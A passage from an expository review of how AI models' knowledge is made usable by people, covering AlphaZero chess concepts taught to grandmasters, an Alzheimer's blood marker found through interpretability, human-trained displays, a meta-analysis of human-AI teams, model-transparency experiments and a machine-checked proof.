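Here $z_t^{+}$ is the activation after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_{t,j}^{-}$ is the activation at the same depth in a rejected line that branches off at move $j$. The inequality requires the idea to be at least as strongly present in the line AlphaZero chose as in the lines it rejected. Reversing the inequality finds ideas about avoiding something, such as losing a piece. As in a sparse autoencoder, minimising $\|v\|_1$ sets most of the entries in $v$ to zero. A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequalities, so the calculation also needs some condition to exclude it. The problem is convex, so a solution that is the best among its near neighbours is also the best overall.

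*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), in an earlier version, describes checks on ideas that already had human labels. Directions for the presence of particular pieces satisfied the inequalities in 99% of new cases, and directions for strategic themes did so in about 92%. Adding a theme's direction to AlphaZero's activations also made the network solve more puzzles on that theme, so the network was using these directions and not merely storing them.

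The search for new ideas produced many candidates, and the researchers used two filters to discard most of them. The first was teachability. For each candidate, they collected other positions that satisfied the same inequalities. They then found an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of these positions, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. Training on these positions helped much more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

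The second filter was novelty. The researchers recorded activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games. They kept a candidate only if they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from AlphaZero's positions than from the grandmasters'. This removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 18 of every 1,000 candidates. The filter is a rough guide to what people know, because the candidates came from AlphaZero's games, which gave those games an advantage in the comparison, and because grandmasters may understand ideas that rarely arise in their own games.

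The surviving ideas had no names, so the researchers used example positions to show them to the players rather than describing them in words, much as a chess coach sets puzzles on a theme. Schut and colleagues thank the four players, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but do not reveal which player got which score.

Each player first tried four puzzles on each of three or four ideas, then studied the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero chose, and finally tried new puzzles on the same ideas without help. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

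| Player | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players went from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51, or from 25% to 47%. (The paper gives player 4's gain as 6 percentage points, which fits 7 correct answers out of 16. Seven out of 15 would make it 9 points.)

In one puzzle, a player moved a bishop straight to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king's position, and then retreated it to the square the player had chosen. That weakness later allows a queen sacrifice for a lasting advantage. The player solved none of four puzzles on this idea before studying AlphaZero's lines and two of four afterwards. On another idea, valuing space above material, a player found AlphaZero's move at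 first but missed it in the final test.

**Four players and about 100 answers are too few to establish much.** Scores rose on 8 of the 13 ideas, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least 8 of the 10 changes would be rises about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per idea with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error seems too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for 8 rises, 2 falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles. The average gain is then less than three standard errors, which is still decent evidence that the players improved.

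The cause of the improvement is less certain, because the experiment had no control group. When the researchers taught an early version of AlphaZero, they compared the chosen positions with random ones, but they didn't do this with people. The players may have learned only that the right answer in these puzzles is usually a quiet, surprising move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think it is less likely with players at this level, who look for such moves anyway. A second group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games would have tested this.

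The scores may also understate what the players learned. In the final test, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then chose another.

The experiment couldn't test complementarity because the players' answers were scored against AlphaZero's moves, so nobody could score higher than the program. But it was stricter than most experiments in one way, because the players took the final test without AlphaZero's help. It is unknown whether they remembered the ideas a month later or won more games with them.

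### A possible blood marker for Alzheimer's disease

In January 2026, Goodfire and the biotechnology company Prima Mente reported that they had found a possible sign of Alzheimer's disease by studying an AI model called Pleiades. The model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on human DNA and the chemical marks on it. Prima Mente had used it to detect Alzheimer's from DNA fragments in blood, but didn't know which properties of the fragments the model relied on.

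Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how the two companies trained a sparse autoencoder on Pleiades's last layer and calculated which of the autoencoder's features contributed most to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with the length of the DNA fragments. The researchers had expected chemical marks called methylation to matter most, because earlier studies had linked them to Alzheimer's.

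They then tried to build a classifier without Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the average and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome. This gave 2,478 variables for each of 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's. They resampled these people 100 times and kept the 11 variables that the program selected in at least 90 of the samples. The final classifier is a weighted sum that a person can read, made up of those 11 variables.

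Resampling the same 81 people can't remove a pattern that arose by chance in that group, so the important test used 25 people from a different cohort:

| Variables in the simple classifier | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, so fragment length probably carries some real information, and the other two kinds of variable added to it. But 25 people form at most 156 pairs of one patient and one healthy person, so moving a single patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom could lower the AUC by about 0.08. The interval for fragment length also overlaps heavily with the other two, so its lead over them is uncertain.

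It is also unclear how much accuracy was lost by using the simple classifier. The opaque classifier had an AUC of 0.82 when Prima Mente introduced it, but Goodfire's written account gives no score for it on the 25 people used to test the simple one, so the 0.04 difference from the simple classifier's 0.78 doesn't measure that loss. The simple classifier's interval, 0.56 to 0.95, is so wide that it could be much worse than the opaque one or somewhat better.

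The signal has some outside support. *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease* examined DNA fragments from 1,446 people and, in an analysis of 645 of them, also detected Alzheimer's from the way the DNA had broken up. This was not a replication of the 11-variable classifier. According to Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, laboratory tests of the markers are still under way.

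Goodfire also warns that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. A sparse autoencoder can't show which it reflects, since Pleiades would use either signal. The classifier did little better than chance on people with Parkinson's disease (AUC 0.51), which at least suggests that it isn't detecting nervous system damage in general.

The translation was meant to help scientists with thousands of possible signals and limited time in the laboratory. They say it changed which signal they pursued first, which is a real use. But the case lacks a comparison group for testing augmentation, because nobody gave the same blood data to a second team without access to Pleiades. Cancer researchers had already used fragment lengths for early detection, so another team might have tried them anyway. The study of 1,446 people suggests there was more than one way to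 arrive at the idea.

### Displays trained on people's decisions

Most methods of translation optimise a mathematical score and leave people to make what they can of the result. Hilgard, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans*, optimised the decisions people make. If $x_i$ is the data for one case, $y_i$ the correct answer, $\phi$ the procedure that turns data into a display, and $h$ the person who looks at the display and decides, the aim is to choose $\phi$ so as to minimise

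$$\sum_i \ell\big(y_i,\,h(\phi(x_i))\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the cost of a wrong decision.

Training a neural network normally requires calculating how a small change in its output would change the error. Here the error depends on a person's decisions, and there is no formula for how people decide. The researchers therefore trained a second network, $\hat h$, to imitate people's decisions. The procedure alternates between two steps. First, people make decisions using the current displays, and $\hat h$ learns to predict those decisions. Then the program adjusts $\phi$ until $\hat h$ makes better decisions, and people see the new displays. Because $\hat h$ learns from new decisions in every round, it only has to be accurate for displays similar to the current ones.

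The first experiment tested maps, which were flat projections of 40 points in three dimensions. The points formed an X or an O when seen from the right direction. The other direction contained only noise on a similar scale, so principal component analysis would not find the right view. Twelve computer science students looked at the projections and said which letter they saw. Their average accuracy rose from 68% in the first round to 91% in the fifth, when three-quarters of them made no mistakes. They were never given the right answers or a machine's prediction.

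A projection on which a machine classifier was perfectly accurate could be unintelligible to people, because it contained all the information but didn't look like a letter. This is a small but clear example of a translation that succeeds because people's perception was part of its training. However, three dimensions are far fewer than 768, and no comparison group of students worked with a fixed projection.

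The second experiment used real loans. People recruited online decided whether to approve an application, with advice from a computer-generated face that represented an assistant, not the applicant. The network controlled the face's expression and learned from people's decisions which expressions led to good choices.

| Condition | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| People with the loan data only | 57.5% |
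| People with the data and the face | 69% |
| People with the data and the model's predicted probability | about 70% |
| Machine alone | 73% |

People performed better with the face, but a plain number helped just as much, and people in both conditions did worse than the machine. The face conveyed more than a yes or a no, because accuracy fell when the researchers swapped faces among applications for which $\hat h$ predicted the same decision. The face also kept people more involved than the number did. Of those who saw the face, 83% said they had relied on the loan data at least as much as on the advice, compared with 47% of those who saw the number.

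A face that nudges people towards a decision doesn't show them a reason they can check. Hilgard and colleagues point out that a designer whose goals differ from the user's could train such a display to serve the designer's goals.

Only the third experiment produced full complementarity, and its doctors were simulated. Each patient's risk depended on diabetes, heart disease and how long the patient had waited before coming to hospital. Only the doctors knew the waiting time, but the model's inputs included the patient's race and income, whose correlation with risk partly stood in for it.

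A model trained for its own accuracy gave weight to race and income and was right 89% of the time, but it worked poorly with simulated doctors. Some doctors assumed the model had already allowed for such things and hardly ever used the waiting time, so they too were right only 89% of the time. Others always added the waiting time, counted part of the risk twice, and were right 67% of the time. A model trained instead on the doctors' decisions learned to leave out race and income, and both kinds of doctor were right every time.

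The model that helped the doctors most would therefore have been less accurate alone. This was possible only because the doctors had information that the model lacked. If a model already makes the best possible use of everything its user knows, no translation can make the user and model together more accurate than the model alone.

### The average over 106 experiments

These cases look less promising when compared with the wider research. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each result as Hedges' $g$, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation.

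| Comparison | Average $g$ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a $g$ of 0.64 means that the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. So augmentation is common, but much of it came from experiments in which the AI alone did better than people alone. In those experiments, people would have done even better by accepting all the AI's answers.

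Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison, nor did telling people how confident the AI was. This is the finding that matters most for translation, because explanations are meant to put a model's result into a form people can use. The results varied widely between experiments, so explanations may still help on some tasks and hurt on others. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that such combinations of factors matter, but they had too few experiments to detect them.

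The kind of task did matter. About 85% of the results came from decisions between fixed options, where the combination did worse than the better partner alone by 0.27 on average. In tasks like creating a text or an image, it did better by 0.19. That gain could be due to chance, since there were only 34 such results, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, again too uncertain to rely on.

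All of these experiments are more than three years old, and AI has since improved a great deal. It now outperforms people on many tasks where people used to do better. If the pattern in the table still holds, full complementarity has become rarer for decisions of this kind.

### Seeing a model's workings and missing its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) studied why showing people how a model works might not help them. In four experiments with a total of 3,800 people, participants used a model to help them estimate the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side.

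Everyone in the experiment saw the same apartments, the same eight measurements of each and, with few exceptions, the same predictions. Only the presentation of the model differed. Some people saw the model's weights along with its predicted price, and others saw the price without the weights. The model used two variables for some people and all eight for others. The two-variable model added \$1,000 for every square foot and \$350,000 for every bathroom.

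The model's weight on bathrooms works for ordinary apartments, where bathrooms increase with overall size, but it misprices unusual ones because it makes an extra bathroom worth as much as 350 square feet. The last two apartments in the first experiment each had one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other had three, so the model's prices were far too high. Someone who understood the model should have expected this error.

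People who saw the transparent model with two variables were clearly the best at guessing what it would predict, which is the usual test of understanding. But they followed its good predictions no more closely than people who saw an opaque model with eight variables, and they were worse at correcting it. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw either transparent model stayed closer to the inflated price than people who saw an opaque one.

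The apartment with two bathrooms had a real selling price, so the researchers could compare errors. People without a model came closest to it, people with an opaque model did worse, and people with a transparent one did worse still. But on ordinary apartments, people did better with a model than without one, though not as well as the model itself. A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices scaled down to the American average, gave similar results.

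In the third experiment, where people had to write down their own estimate before they saw the model, the transparent version no longer made them worse at correcting mistakes. There were two likely reasons. People may have noticed the strange layout because they had looked at the apartment before any weights distracted them. Or their own first guess may have been a better starting point than their guess of what the model would predict, which they had in front of them in the first two experiments.

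The fourth experiment distinguished between these explanations by removing the step of guessing the model's prediction. People who saw the transparent model still did worse. Half of the participants also saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the model more, and the disadvantage of the transparent version essentially disappeared. The weights had apparently taken attention that people needed to notice the odd apartment.

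Transparency hindered participants in the price experiments, who were using the model to judge one apartment after another, but it helped people who were looking for faults in a model. In the pneumonia case, doctors and researchers found a dangerous mistake about asthma because the model was readable. They were inspecting the model itself and had time to consider each part. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also benefited from transparency when they chose the unusual apartments, because they could see from the weights that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms.

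The participants were not experts, and all four experiments used one simple kind of model. A property valuer might have noticed, without being warned, that a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms was unusual. Still, the results show that a good score for understanding doesn't guarantee better decisions, so researchers have to measure both. They also suggest some easy ways to improve how people use models, such as asking people for their own judgement first, warning them about unusual cases, and hiding the weights until they ask to see them.

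### Relying on a proof that nobody can survey

People can sometimes use a machine's result without translation because they have another way to check it. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, and *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

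Reading the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis at one line every five seconds, for 2,000 hours a year, would take almost 12 years. Yet the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified it as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks. Mathematicians can rely on the result without following the argument, but they need to trust Lean's checking program and confirm that the theorem, as stated in Lean, really is the Riemann hypothesis.

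Michael Rubinstein (2026), an outside mathematician, confirmed the result with separate computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Those checks also confirmed a second version of the proof, posted on 25 November, which has only 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original. One person could read the second version in about 106 hours at the same reading speed, but might still not understand why the theorem is true.

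Few results from machine learning come with this kind of guarantee. No program can certify that a patient has Alzheimer's disease or that an apartment is worth \$1.2 million, because the answer depends on facts about the world as well as logic. For predictions like these, people have to judge the model by its record on similar cases or find a way to recognise when it will fail.
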